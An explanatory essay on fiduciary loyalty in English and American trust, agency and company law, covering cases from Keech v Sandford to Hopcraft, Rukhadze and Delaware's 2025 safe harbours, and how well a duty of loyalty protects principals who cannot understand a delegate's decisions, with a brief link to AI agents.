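# Fiduciary loyalty as a substitute for understanding: trust law, agency law and AI systems

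## What a fiduciary is, and the problem the duty of loyalty solves

A fiduciary is a person or body that holds power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Trustees, company directors, solicitors and many kinds of agent are fiduciaries. The person they serve is called the principal or, in a trust, the beneficiary. The duty of loyalty distinguishes fiduciaries from everyone else who does work for somebody. They must act in the principal's interests, and may not act in their own or a third party's. The duty comes from equity, a body of law that the English Court of Chancery built up alongside the common law. Courts in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia still develop it case by case.

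The best-known early case is *Keech v Sandford* (1726). Someone who held a lease on the profits of a market left it by will to a trustee, to hold for a child. Before the lease ran out, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused. A lease of market profits gave him nothing to seize if the rent went unpaid, so he would have had to rely on the tenant's promise to pay, which a child could not make binding. The trustee then took a new lease for himself. He was sued on the child's behalf, and the Lord Chancellor ordered him to hand over the lease and the profits he had made since the renewal. In return, the trustee was indemnified against the obligations in the lease.

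The Lord Chancellor found no fraud, and there was clear evidence that the landlord had refused to renew the lease for the child. The child arguably lost nothing, since the landlord would never have granted the child a lease. Nor could a child understand the transaction or consent to it. The Lord Chancellor conceded that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". He held to the rule because few trustees would renew leases for their beneficiaries if a refusal freed them to take the leases themselves. A trustee who gains from a refusal has a reason to ask half-heartedly, and the beneficiary cannot tell whether he did. Nearly three centuries later the UK Supreme Court, in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025), still cited the case as the leading authority for the strict rule against fiduciaries' profits.

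### Why instructions, monitoring and results fall short

Economists call the underlying problem in *Keech* an agency problem. In *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, the Harvard law professor Robert Sitkoff (2014) places this problem at the core of every fiduciary relationship. One person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to take discretionary actions that affect the principal's welfare, and the principal can observe those actions only imperfectly. Discretion is the power to choose among actions that the principal has not specified in advance. Economists use "agent" for anyone in this delegated role, including trustees and directors. The legal term is narrower and covers only someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

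Principals cannot fully solve this problem by replacing the delegate's discretion with detailed instructions. Nobody can foresee every contingency, and writing an instruction for each one they can foresee would take more effort than it is worth. Whoever made the will in *Keech* could hardly have planned for a landlord who objected to child tenants. Detailed instructions are an even worse remedy when the delegate is an expert. A principal who dictates an investment manager's every trade prevents the manager from using the judgement they were hired for.

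People often hire a delegate because they lack the skill to do the work, and that same lack of skill stops them from monitoring it effectively. A client can watch a surgeon or a tax lawyer all day and learn very little about whether the work is good.

The remaining option is to judge a fiduciary by results, which anyone can see but which also depend on luck. In Sitkoff's example, an estate agent cannot find a buyer at the owner's price. The agent may have been idle, the owner may have asked too much, or the market may have slumped, and the owner can seldom tell which.

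Paying an agent by results narrows the gap between the agent's interests and the owner's but does not close it. Suppose an agent on a 5 per cent commission could add $1,000 to the sale price with $100 worth of extra effort. An owner selling without an agent would make that effort, but the agent would earn only $50 from it and so has no financial reason to. The effort would be worthwhile for the agent only if it added at least $2,000 to the price. The only way to close the gap completely is to sell the house to the agent, but few agents could afford to buy houses regularly, and the owner would still depend on the agent's honesty about what the house was worth.

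Fiduciary law leaves the fiduciary with discretion. As Sitkoff describes it, the fiduciary acts freely, and the principal may afterwards challenge the action in court as disloyal or careless. The threat of liability is meant to guide the fiduciary's decisions. Nobody could write a contract that covers every situation in advance, so the duties are broad standards. A court in effect completes the contract later by asking what the parties would have agreed to had they foreseen the situation.

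One advantage of a duty of loyalty is that a breach is often easier to recognise than a bad decision. Someone has to know about shares to judge whether a trustee paid a sensible price for them, but a person with no expertise can understand that the trustee bought them from himself. The principal still has to find out who the seller was, and a dishonest fiduciary will hide it.

### Loyalty and care

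Fiduciaries also owe a duty of care, which requires them to act with competence and diligence. They can breach this duty without breaching the duty of loyalty, and vice versa. Courts judge care objectively, against what a reasonable or prudent person would have done in similar circumstances. If the principal engaged the fiduciary for a special skill, courts use the standard of a prudent person with that skill.

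In *Hopcraft*, the UK Supreme Court retells a case in which agents were successful but disloyal, *Hovenden & Sons v Millhoff* (1900). Hovenden bought £28,000 worth of cigars and cigarettes from Millhoff on the advice of its own buyers, then discovered that Millhoff had been paying those buyers 2.5 per cent of the invoices, £700 in all. A jury found that the prices were not excessive and set the damages at one farthing, a quarter of a penny. Judged by results, the buyers had done their job, but the Court of Appeal made Millhoff pay Hovenden the whole £700. One of the judges, A. L. Smith, thought Hovenden had lost money, because a seller willing to give up £700 of the price would have sold for £700 less.

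A trustee can be loyal and still breach the duty of care. Suppose he puts a beneficiary's entire fund into one company without reading its accounts, and the company collapses. He was loyal because he owned no stake in the company, earned no commission and sincerely believed it would make the beneficiary rich. If he had spread the money prudently and lost some of it in a general market fall, he would have breached neither the duty of loyalty nor the duty of care, because a fiduciary does not guarantee a good outcome.

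Loyalty concerns whose interests the decision served, and scholars disagree about how much it depends on the fiduciary's thinking. Galoob and Leib, in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, argue that loyalty depends at least partly on how a fiduciary deliberates and how that deliberation connects with what she does. On their account, a fiduciary whose commitment to the principal is too flimsy falls short of loyalty. Sitkoff takes the core of the duty to be deterrence, which aims to change conduct. The two views are compatible in practice because a court cannot observe deliberation directly. It can observe a payment or a personal stake, and in *Keech* the court acted on the stake alone, without finding that the trustee had thought disloyally.

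Enforcing the duty of care, by contrast, raises the problem of expertise again. A court has to use the industry's norms and practices to decide whether the work was good enough. A principal who cannot follow the work will usually need another expert to say that it was careless.

### Who owes the duty

Some people owe a duty of loyalty because of the position they hold, whether or not anyone ever mentions the duty. The trustee is the model, and judges extended the duty by analogy to company directors, business partners and solicitors. Agents usually owe it too, although the terms of the agency determine its scope.

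The duty can also arise from the facts of a relationship. In *Hopcraft* the UK Supreme Court held that a person becomes a fiduciary when he takes responsibility for managing another's property or affairs and knows, or ought to appreciate, that the other will expect loyalty. The undertaking may be express, or a court may infer it from what the person did. The test is objective, so a person can become a fiduciary without having thought about it. In *Lyell v Kennedy* (1889), a man managed a dead landowner's property, purporting to act as agent for heirs whom nobody had yet identified. The House of Lords treated him as a fiduciary even though the heirs had not appointed him.

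American courts reach a similar result by slightly different reasoning. In *Burdett v Miller* (1992), a federal appeals court imposed fiduciary duties on an investment adviser, a role that does not carry them automatically. Judge Richard Posner's opinion reasoned that the adviser had presented himself as expert and trustworthy, the client had trusted him, and the client could not monitor the kind of expertise he claimed. Sitkoff reads the case as a response to an agency problem. On this reading, fiduciary duties can arise outside the usual categories when the same problem is present.

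The British court is more cautious about deriving the duty from need. It accepts that principals are typically vulnerable and trusting, but treats both conditions as consequences of the fiduciary's undertaking and holds that neither can create the duty by itself. In *Galambos v Perez* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada had already rejected the argument that power on one side and dependence on the other are enough. The two approaches are closer than they look, because the adviser in *Burdett* had invited his client's trust. But the British rule limits how far loyalty can substitute for understanding, since being unable to follow what another person is doing does not by itself entitle anyone to that person's loyalty. The court pointed out that people trust plumbers every day without being able to follow their work, and that this does not make plumbers fiduciaries.

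### The car dealers in *Hopcraft*

The *Hopcraft* appeals tested that limit. Three customers had bought four used cars on credit between 2014 and 2017. In each sale the dealer found the customer finance, and the lender paid the dealer a commission. Nobody told Amy Hopcraft, a 22-year-old student nurse, that her dealer received £183.26. Mr Wrench, a postman, bought two cars, with commissions of £179.85 and £408.98. Both dealers had said they would get him the best rate or terms, and the only hint of a commission was a clause in the standard terms saying that one might be payable. Mr Johnson, a factory supervisor, was buying his first car, for £6,499, and his dealer received £1,650.95. The dealer also had an undisclosed agreement to offer all its finance business to the lender first.

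Mr Wrench's second purchase shows the conflict of interest most plainly. The dealer could set his interest rate anywhere between 3.25 and 8.25 per cent, and part of its commission depended on how far above the minimum it went. It chose 4.32 per cent. (The Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, banned commissions of this kind in 2021.)

In October 2024 the Court of Appeal held that all four dealers were fiduciaries because they had undertaken to find finance that was competitive and suited to the customer. The ruling shocked the car finance industry, since a vast number of car sales share the same features. On 1 August 2025 the Supreme Court reversed it. The court reasoned that the dealers remained sellers until the deal closed, and that finding finance was a means of selling the car, much like offering an extended warranty. By offering to look for the best deal, the dealers had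 not promised to set their own interests aside, and none had authority to commit the customer to a loan.

The customers' barrister, Robert Weir KC, argued that dealer and customer might be opponents while they haggled over the car, but were on the same side once they had agreed a price and were looking for a loan. The court rejected this division because a customer who needs credit has not agreed to buy anything until the credit is acceptable, and the dealer might have to cut its price if the finance fell through.

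The judges called the dealer's position as an arm's-length seller "irreconcilably hostile" to a fiduciary duty. A comment in an email from Neil Foster to a legal academics' mailing list accepts the result but finds that reasoning circular, because the relationship would not be at arm's length if the dealer did owe loyalty. It adds that professional fiduciaries work for fees too. The criticism applies more to the label than to the decision, which also rests on the fact that every customer knew the dealer wanted to sell a car. That reason is weaker for the commission, because Mr Wrench could see that his dealer wanted a sale but had no way of seeing that it earned more by charging him a higher rate.

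The court accepted that the outcome might differ for a service that only makes sense if the provider puts personal interests aside. Customers can still have a remedy when fiduciary law doesn't apply. Mr Johnson won the amount of the commission on his loan, with interest, under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which lets courts reopen unfair credit relationships. The commission was 25 per cent of the sum lent and 55 per cent of the total charge for credit, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025). But the Act requires courts to weigh all the circumstances, and non-disclosure alone may not be enough. A true fiduciary who took an undisclosed commission would have had to give it up whether or not the relationship was unfair.

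### The claim to be tested

These cases rest on the claim that if a delegate owes a duty of loyalty, a principal who does not understand the decisions can still be adequately protected and can validly delegate them. *Keech* is good evidence for the claim about protection, at least where the disloyalty is discovered. It is weaker evidence for the claim about validity, because an adult, rather than the child, delegated the decisions by will. Someone who delegates decisions she cannot understand must consent herself, and it is fair to ask what she has consented to. This question has become pressing for AI agents, which are software that acts for a user. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) analyses them as a new case of the agency problem. The NYU Information Law Institute's *AI and Agency Law* research programme starts from the premise that people cannot meaningfully consent to a contract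 with an AI whose tasks they cannot understand, and treats that as a reason to demand loyalty.

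## Drafting the ban on self-dealing

A duty of loyalty can protect someone who does not understand a fiduciary's decisions only if a court can tell when the fiduciary has broken it. Much therefore depends on how the ban on self-dealing is worded. Self-dealing means using fiduciary power in a transaction from which the fiduciary gains personally. Suppose a trustee sells his own cottage to the trust for £300,000. If the drafter has forbidden all such sales, the beneficiary can undo this one by showing that the trustee was the seller. If the drafter has allowed fair sales, this one stands provided that £300,000 was a proper price and the trust had good reason to buy a cottage.

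An outright ban is easy to apply, but it also stops good transactions. For example, a trustee might sell his own cottage to the trust for less than any stranger would accept. A fairness test would allow this sale, but it would require a trial about what the cottage was worth several years earlier and whether the trustee would have bought it from anyone else. A beneficiary relies on a trustee because she cannot answer such questions herself.

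English judges settled on the ban for trustees and company directors long ago. American company law has moved towards tests of fairness and independent approval, most recently in Delaware in 2025.

### No conflict, no profit, no further inquiry

In *Aberdeen Railway v Blaikie* (1854), a railway company ordered iron fittings for its track from a firm in which one of its directors, Blaikie, was a partner. The railway later refused to take the full order, and the firm sued. Blaikie had a duty as a director to buy at the lowest price he could get, but as a partner he wanted the highest. The House of Lords held that the contract did not bind the railway. Lord Cranworth stated what lawyers now call the no-conflict rule: a fiduciary may not enter into a transaction in which he has "a personal interest conflicting, or which possibly may conflict" with the interests he has to protect. He conceded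 that the terms might have been as good as anyone else would have offered, or better, but refused to hear argument about whether they were fair.

The no-profit rule limits what a fiduciary may gain from the position. Its usual source is *Bray v Ford* (1896), a libel case about a solicitor who helped govern a Yorkshire college and also charged it for legal work. Lord Herschell said that a fiduciary "is not, unless otherwise expressly provided, entitled to make a profit". He based the rule on the danger that, human nature being what it is, interest would sway a fiduciary more than duty, and he doubted that the rule rested on morality. On that view, a court can order a fiduciary to pay without calling him dishonest.

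The no-conflict and no-profit rules usually catch the same conduct, but they can give different results when the principal could not have taken the opportunity itself. In *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942), a cinema company could not afford all the shares in its own subsidiary, so its directors bought some with their own money and later sold them at a profit. The House of Lords made them pay the profit to the company. By then the company had new owners, who in effect recovered part of the price they had paid for it. If a drafter writes only a no-conflict rule, directors in this position can argue that they had no conflict of interest because the company could not have bought the shares.

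In New York, *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928) applied similar thinking to business partners. Salmon managed a hotel lease for which Meinhard had put up half the money. Near the end of the term, the landlord offered Salmon a much larger lease, and he took it without telling Meinhard. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that joint venturers owe each other "the finest loyalty" and gave Meinhard a share in the new lease. The phrase is famous but gives a drafter very little to work with. Cardozo's specific complaint is more useful. He objected that Salmon heard of the opportunity because he had control and kept quiet about it, so Meinhard never had a chance to compete.

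The Restatements, in which the American Law Institute sets out case law as numbered rules, come closer to a usable text. *Self Dealing Trustees and the Exoneration Clause*, an article in the St. John's Law Review, quotes the *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* (1959), under which a trustee with power to sell trust property has "a duty not to sell to himself", even in good faith and at a fair price. American courts enforce this duty through the no-further-inquiry rule. The beneficiary must prove that the trustee had a personal interest in the transaction. The trustee can then defend the transaction by showing that the trust's terms authorised it, a court approved it, or the beneficiary gave informed consent. Otherwise, the beneficiary can set the transaction aside, and the judge hears no evidence about the price or the trustee's motives.

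The transaction is voidable, which means it stands unless the beneficiary objects. She can keep the cottage if it doubles in value, or hand it back and recover the £300,000 if it loses half its value. The trustee carries the whole risk, so a well-advised trustee will sell the cottage to someone else.

American law relaxes the rule when a trustee sells trust property to someone close to them, such as a spouse, a sibling or their own lawyer. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most states have adopted in some form, only presumes that a conflict of interest tainted such a sale. The trustee may rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the price was fair and that the relationship did not affect the deal.

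The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) forbids an agent to deal with the principal as an adverse party, or to take a material benefit from a third party, in connection with the agency. The principal can consent after disclosure, but the agent must still deal fairly, and fair dealing without consent is not enough. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act is more lenient. It protects an agent who acts competently for the principal's best interest from liability "solely because the agent also benefits from the act", a passage that JD Supra's *Sole Interest or Best Interest* quotes with disapproval. The leniency makes sense because people often give these powers to relatives, and a daughter who pays for repairs to her mother's house may also live there.

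### Honest fiduciaries in *Boardman v Phipps*

The hardest test of the strict rules involved a textile company called Lester & Harris. Charles Phipps had died in 1944 and left his estate in trust, including 8,000 of the company's 30,000 shares. The company was doing badly. In December 1956 the trust's solicitor, Tom Boardman, and one of the beneficiaries, Tom Phipps, attended its annual meeting to represent the trust's shares. The board was hostile, and the two men decided that the only remedy was to take control of the company.

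The trust could not buy the shares itself. Hicks explains in *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps* that the trust lacked the money, its terms did not allow the purchase, and a court would probably have refused to change them. According to the House of Lords judgment in *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), the active trustee, an accountant named Wilfred Fox, testified that he would not have considered buying the shares "under any circumstances". He was "only too glad" when the two men proposed to bid with their own money.

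Their disclosure to everyone else was less complete. The Court of Appeal's *Phipps v Boardman* (1965) records that nobody consulted the widow, who was still a trustee but had senile dementia. The third trustee, Mrs Noble, received a letter about the bid and asked where the money would come from, adding "The trust fund, I presume". Boardman corrected her, and she did not write again. Nobody told John Phipps, Tom's elder brother, about the decision to bid at the time, though he was entitled to five-eighteenths of the estate. Boardman also used his position as the trust's solicitor to get the list of shareholders, and the circular to them drew on information from the annual meeting. In later negotiations he obtained detailed trading accounts and told the company's chairman that he was acting for the trust.

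The bid worked, and the two men bought 21,986 shares for about £94,500 (2,925 at £3 and 19,061 at £4 10s). Boardman became chairman and sold the company's Australian business and its Coventry factory. The company distributed capital of £5 17s 6d a share, so the trust received £47,000 on its 8,000 shares. Boardman and Tom Phipps received about £129,000, some £34,600 more than they had paid, and still owned their shares. The usual estimate of their total profit is £75,000.

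John Phipps sued for his five-eighteenths, which would be about £20,800 of that sum. He did not allege dishonesty. He won before Mr Justice Wilberforce, unanimously in the Court of Appeal, and by three votes to two in the House of Lords. The majority saw a possible conflict because the trustees might have wanted Boardman's advice on whether to try to buy the shares, and he could no longer have given it impartially. Lord Upjohn, dissenting, thought liability required a "real sensible possibility of conflict" and found none because the trust was never going to buy the shares.

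The remedy was an account of profits, which makes a fiduciary hand over the gains from a breach even if the principal lost nothing. The original order, which Hicks found among the printed papers for the appeal, declared that the two men held five-eighteenths of the shares as constructive trustees, meaning that the law treated them as holding those shares on trust for John Phipps. It also provided for an inquiry into how much the two should keep for their "work and skill". John Phipps settled for money instead of taking the shares, which were by then worth about half of what they had cost. Boardman's son later told Hicks that the allowance might have been as much as 60 per cent of the net profit, but admitted that his memory was hazy. At that rate John Phipps would have received about £8,300.

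The result makes no sense as compensation, because the trust was £47,000 better off. It also gives a fiduciary in Boardman's position a reason to leave a badly run company alone, which would cost the beneficiaries money. But the facts are less favourable to him than the short version of the case suggests. He had used the trust's name and information, and he could have given all the beneficiaries a full account before he bought anything. The rule penalised him for skipping that step, even though he acted in good faith.

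### *Rukhadze* and the profit that might have been honest

In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025), three businessmen asked the UK Supreme Court to overrule *Boardman* and *Regal*. They had held senior positions in a business that recovered assets for clients. While still there, they secured for themselves the chance to do this work for the family of a dead Georgian billionaire, then resigned and did it. According to a 2025 note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, they were ordered to pay $134 million, which was their profit of $179 million less an allowance of 25 per cent.

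The appellants argued that the existing rule was old-fashioned and could be too harsh. They proposed a "but for" test, which would let fiduciaries keep any profit they could have made without breaching their duty. Seven justices unanimously dismissed the appeal, in four judgments.

Lord Briggs, writing for the majority, thought the rule's main purpose was deterrence. A fiduciary's profits belong to the principal from the moment they arise, and the fiduciary must disclose them and pay them over. He thought this obligation deterred fiduciaries because it was inevitable, which it would no longer be if they could later argue that they would have made the money anyway. He relied on the allowance for work and skill to keep the rule from being too harsh. Lady Rose added that any large change should come from Parliament, because it had recently codified directors' duties in the Companies Act 2006.

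The proposed test would have been especially hard on a principal with little information. Many disloyal fiduciaries could claim that the principal would have agreed if asked, and the principal would then have to argue about how they would have answered. Fiduciaries who expected a refusal would do better not to ask. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, defends the strict approach because it pushes fiduciaries to disclose their plans and get actual consent.

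*Rukhadze* is a somewhat weaker precedent than its panel of seven judges would suggest. The trial judge had found that the men would not have made the profits without their breach, so they would have lost even under the test they proposed. Lord Leggatt thought that the law already included such a causal test and that these facts met it. Lord Burrows accepted that a breach must cause the profit, but refused to consider what the fiduciary might have earned lawfully instead. A better challenge would involve honest fiduciaries who risked their own money and made gains that their principals could not have made without them. *Accounting for Profits* doubts that even this would succeed.

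The judges also left the allowance vague. In *Rukhadze*, men who had diverted a business opportunity got an allowance worth about $45 million, which the Supreme Court did not review because the claimants were refused permission to appeal on the point. Lord Burrows would ordinarily give no allowance for a deliberate or cynical breach. Lord Briggs thought that uncertainty about the allowance helped to deter breaches, but the Cambridge note describes that reasoning as unconvincing. A drafter can avoid the uncertainty by stating who qualifies for an allowance and how to calculate it.

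Stevens, an Oxford law professor who agrees with the result, raises another objection, to the deterrence theory itself. On an academic mailing list, he asked what Lord Briggs would want the rule to be if it turned out to have no effect on how fiduciaries behave. Lord Briggs based his argument on a view of human temptation, not on any measurement of fiduciaries' conduct. Stevens also treats the no-profit rule as independent of the no-conflict rule, and points out that Lord Upjohn dissented in *Boardman* because he had merged the two.

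### Who has to prove what

A strict rule is easier to justify by problems of evidence than by psychology. The land register shows who sold the cottage, but the trustee holds most of the evidence about whether £300,000 was a good price. He probably chose the valuer, wrote the minutes and kept the correspondence, so even an expert hired by the beneficiary would be working from his files. *Pernicious Loyalty* accordingly describes the burdens of proof that accompany fiduciary loyalty as a common answer to the opportunism that unmonitored discretion encourages.

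Instead of banning self-dealing outright, a drafter can forbid a class of transactions, list the exceptions, and make the fiduciary prove that one applies. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs American workplace pension plans, does this. It prohibits a plan's fiduciaries from causing the plan to buy services from a "party in interest", a category that includes firms already serving the plan, but exempts necessary services at reasonable prices.

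In *Cunningham v Cornell University* (2025), Cornell employees alleged that their retirement plans had paid outside firms too much for record-keeping and administration. Cornell relied on the exemption for reasonable compensation, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Clarifies ERISA Prohibited Transaction Pleading Standards* (2025). The US Supreme Court had to decide which side must raise that exemption. If employees had to allege at the outset that it did not apply, they would need facts about the fee negotiations before they could demand any documents.

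The Court ruled unanimously for the employees on 17 April 2025. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Supreme Court Lowers the Bar for Pleading ERISA Prohibited-Transaction Claims* (2025), the exemptions are affirmative defences, which the defendant must plead and prove. An employee can therefore start a case by alleging only that a prohibited transaction took place.

The Court acknowledged that this could let more meritless claims through. Bloomberg Government's *Cornell Workers Score SCOTUS Revival of Retirement Plan Suit* (2025) reported that lawyers had predicted more litigation, higher administrative costs and hefty settlements if the workers won. The worry is reasonable, because almost every pension plan has to pay somebody to keep its records, and a ban that covers transactions every fiduciary must make will generate suits against careful fiduciaries as well as careless ones. The objection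 is weaker when the ban is on a trustee selling his own cottage to the trust, because hardly any trustee needs to do that.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

A fiduciary who would certainly lose in court may still profit from disloyalty if he is unlikely to be sued. Sitkoff cites an early economic treatment of fiduciary duties, *The Fiduciary Relationship* by Cooter and Freedman (1991), and the calculation is simple. Let *g* be the gain from self-dealing, and let *p* be the probability that the principal discovers it and wins. If the only penalty is to give up the gain, the fiduciary keeps *g* unless he is caught, so his expected profit is (1 − *p*)*g*, which is positive whenever *p* is less than 1.

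To remove that profit, the law needs an extra sanction *s*, which only those who are caught will pay. Its expected cost must at least match the expected profit:

*ps* ≥ (1 − *p*)*g*, so *s* ≥ *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

For a gain of 100, the results are:

| Probability of being caught | Expected profit if the gain is the only penalty | Extra sanction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75 | 300 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 100 |
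| 0.75 | 25 | about 33 |

An account of profits by itself adds no sanction beyond the loss of the profit. The inevitability that Lord Briggs valued is therefore not enough for deterrence. Liability may be inevitable once the facts come out, but a fiduciary who hides a profit is betting that they won't. The duty to reveal the profit formally addresses this problem, but only an honest fiduciary will perform it.

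Under the formula, the no-further-inquiry rule also has the benefit of reducing the extra sanction required. The probability *p* is the chance that the principal discovers the transaction multiplied by the chance that she then wins. If each is one half, *p* is 0.25 and the extra sanction has to be 300. A rule that excludes arguments about fairness doesn't make discovery more likely, but it makes her almost certain to win once she discovers the transaction. That raises *p* to nearly 0.5 and cuts the extra sanction to about 100. Strict liability can thus partly replace heavy penalties, which courts are reluctant to impose.

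An allowance has the opposite effect. If the fiduciary in the last row of the table keeps 25 per cent of the gain even when caught, his expected profit rises from 25 to about 44. Whether he is better off depends on how much unpaid work the gain took. If his labour was worth 25, the allowance only pays him for it.

In the model, fiduciaries care only about money and know their chances of being caught, and neither is quite true. Real sanctions also include legal costs, removal from office, professional discipline and a ruined reputation. These may be more than enough to deter a solicitor but matter very little to a relative who will never be a trustee again. A more troubling implication is that the account of profits falls most heavily on people who act openly. Boardman told Fox about the bid in writing, so his chance of being found out was high and his expected profit under the rule was close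 to zero. Someone who had bought the shares through a nominee company would have been less likely to be found out. A drafter who wants to correct this should attach the extra sanction to concealment and require a fiduciary who acts openly but without authority to give up only the profit.

### Whether a good deal should be a defence

John Langbein, a trust law scholar at Yale, made the best-known case for relaxing the ban. Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, would require trustees to act in the beneficiary's best interest rather than the beneficiary's sole interest. A trustee with a conflict could then defend a transaction by proving that it had served the beneficiary. He begins by arguing that conflicts are common, both in family life and in dealings with other service providers. People who set up trusts often choose a trustee whose conflict they know about, and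 even a trustee's fee creates a conflict with the beneficiary's interest.

Langbein's argument is partly historical. The strict rule took shape when the Court of Chancery was bad at finding facts, so it was reasonable for the court not to inquire into whether a transaction was fair. Modern courts hear witnesses in person and can compel disclosure of documents, and modern trustees keep better records. Langbein thinks that courts can now tell a fair transaction from a corrupt one, and that a rule barring the inquiry sacrifices good transactions without any benefit.

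An Illinois case, *In re Will of Gleeson* (1955), shows how the ban can penalize an honest trustee. A farmer rented land from Mary Gleeson, who named him as trustee in her will. She died two weeks before his lease ran out. He stayed on as tenant for one more year, then let the land to somebody else. He argued that good tenants were hard to find at such short notice. The court made him account for his profits from the farm, and treated his honesty and the absence of any loss as irrelevant.

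Melanie Leslie, of the Cardozo School of Law, replied to Langbein later in 2005. She did not think better courts had solved the problem, because a beneficiary must suspect something before she can sue, and a trial about fairness is expensive and uncertain when the trustee controls the information. She also rejected Langbein's comparison with company law. Shareholders can sell their shares and investors monitor directors, whereas a trust beneficiary usually cannot leave and no share price falls when her trustee does badly. Under the ban, trustees who find a good deal can still ask for consent or go to court before they make it.

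In another article from the same year, Leslie (2005) treats fiduciary duties as a public good. If individual trusts weaken these duties, trustees in general may take them less seriously, and people who never agreed to the change will bear some of the harm. Leslie's later *Helping Nonprofits Police Themselves* looks to trust law for an answer to self-dealing on non-profit boards, a problem that a decade of scandals, bad publicity and Congressional hearings had failed to fix.

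The two scholars are closer on loyalty than the dispute suggests. *John Langbein Awarded the Frankel Fiduciary Prize* (Advisor Perspectives, 2019) reported that Langbein called the duty of loyalty the first principle of trust law. He objects to a rule of proof rather than to the duty itself, and his own proposal keeps the burden on the trustee. Leslie pointed to cases in which courts spared amateur trustees. The judges usually left the rule intact and found a way around it, for example by deciding that the person who made the trust had impliedly authorised the transaction. Critics of the rule reply that if judges are already making exceptions, they might as well do so openly.

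Leslie's argument is stronger than Langbein's when the principal cannot monitor the fiduciary. Langbein's defence would again make the quality of the decision the main issue at trial, and that is the issue on which the beneficiary is weakest. Putting the burden of proof on the trustee helps her only if she can recognise a bad answer. But *Gleeson* is a difficulty for Leslie, because two weeks is not long to get a court's approval. A narrow exception would deal with this by requiring the trustee to show urgency, tell the beneficiaries at once, and end the conflict as soon as he could.

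### Delaware's safe harbours

Delaware, whose law governs many of the largest American companies, chose the opposite approach for corporate insiders. Its courts had long required a controlling shareholder who dealt with the company to prove "entire fairness", meaning a fair process and a fair price. The controller could avoid that test by getting approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. In March 2025 the state enacted Senate Bill 21, which rewrote section 144 of its corporation law. Either approval is now enough for most transactions with a controller, but a transaction that takes the company private still needs both.

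These conditions are safe harbours, so anyone who meets them escapes liability. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports that the protection covers damages and "equitable relief" for breach of fiduciary duty. An account of profits is an equitable remedy, so a controller who has the right approval can keep a gain that an English trustee would have to surrender. The change also applies to past transactions, except those in litigation on or before 17 February 2025, when legislators introduced the bill.

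Shareholders challenged the law in *Rutledge v Clearway Energy Group LLC*. They argued that the safe harbours unconstitutionally stripped the Court of Chancery of its equitable jurisdiction, and that the law eliminated claims shareholders had already acquired (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026 and upheld the amendments. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to have such transactions approved by an informed committee of disinterested directors, by disinterested minority shareholders, or by both.

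Delaware's method shifts the inquiry from the price to whether the approvers were informed and disinterested. That is a reasonable substitute for a ban when a company has directors who understand the transaction and can refuse it. The beneficiary of a family trust has no such directors. If a drafter copied the Delaware rule into her trust deed and let her approval alone validate the trustee's sale of his cottage, her protection would depend on her own judgement of a deal she could not assess.

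## Getting valid consent to a conflict of interest

A fiduciary with a conflict of interest may still go ahead if the principal gives informed consent, which means that she agrees after he has disclosed all the material facts. Here fiduciary law does require some understanding from her. If a trustee proposes to sell a field that he wants to buy himself, the beneficiary must know that he wants to buy it, along with anything else he knows that could change her answer, though she need not know what the field is worth.

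### What section 8.06 requires

Under section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal's consent excuses what would otherwise be an agent's breach of loyalty only if the agent obtains it in good faith, discloses the material facts and otherwise deals fairly with the principal. The consent must also concern a specific transaction, or a specified type of transaction that the parties could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the agency.

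The duty to disclose extends to facts that the agent should know would affect the principal's judgement, so he cannot avoid it by choosing not to find out. He need not disclose facts to a principal who has indicated that she already knows them or does not wish to know them. A busy or trusting principal can therefore choose to consent without knowing the facts, which is in tension with the idea of informed consent. But the agent must still deal fairly with her, so he cannot set an unfair price.

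The consent also has to be specific. In *Defining agency and its scope* (2015), DeMott, the Duke law professor who was in charge of drafting the Restatement, compares it with consent to a physical injury. Someone who agrees to a fist fight has not agreed to have a finger bitten off. Delaware's Court of Chancery reasoned similarly about company directors in *Seinfeld v Slager* (2012). Shareholders had approved a pay plan that put no meaningful limit on the stock that directors could award themselves. The court held that this approval did not cover the awards, and that the directors had to prove them fair.

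Courts sometimes infer consent from the way a business works. A photographer who specialised in babies sued her picture agency for accepting baby pictures from her competitors. She lost because an agency of that kind has to offer its customers a choice. In *Rivkin v Century 21* (2008), New York's highest court held that two estate agents from one firm may bid on the same house for different clients. But a single agent who bids on it for two clients needs informed consent from both, since he cannot get the best price for each.

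An agent who never asked cannot defend himself by showing that the principal would have agreed, as DeMott notes.

### A trustee who wants to buy trust land

Suppose a trust owns a field that would fetch £200,000 as farmland. The trustee farms next door and offers £220,000 for it. He has also heard that the council may soon allow houses on the field, which would make it worth several times as much.

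If the only beneficiary is a competent adult, the trustee can ask for her consent to the sale. He has to tell her that he is the buyer, what he has heard about the council, and that she is free to refuse. Under the Uniform Trust Code, her consent is invalid if she did not know her rights or the material facts. Once she hears about the houses, she can see that £220,000 may be far too little, even if she knows nothing about farmland. If he doesn't tell her about them, she can ask a court to undo the sale.

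Now suppose she receives the trust's income for life, and the capital then goes to her six-year-old son and any children she has later. Her son is too young to consent, and the other children do not exist yet. American law sometimes lets a parent consent for a child, but not when their interests conflict, as they may here. A field earns little rent, so the mother might welcome a sale that raised her income, while her children would lose the gain from building.

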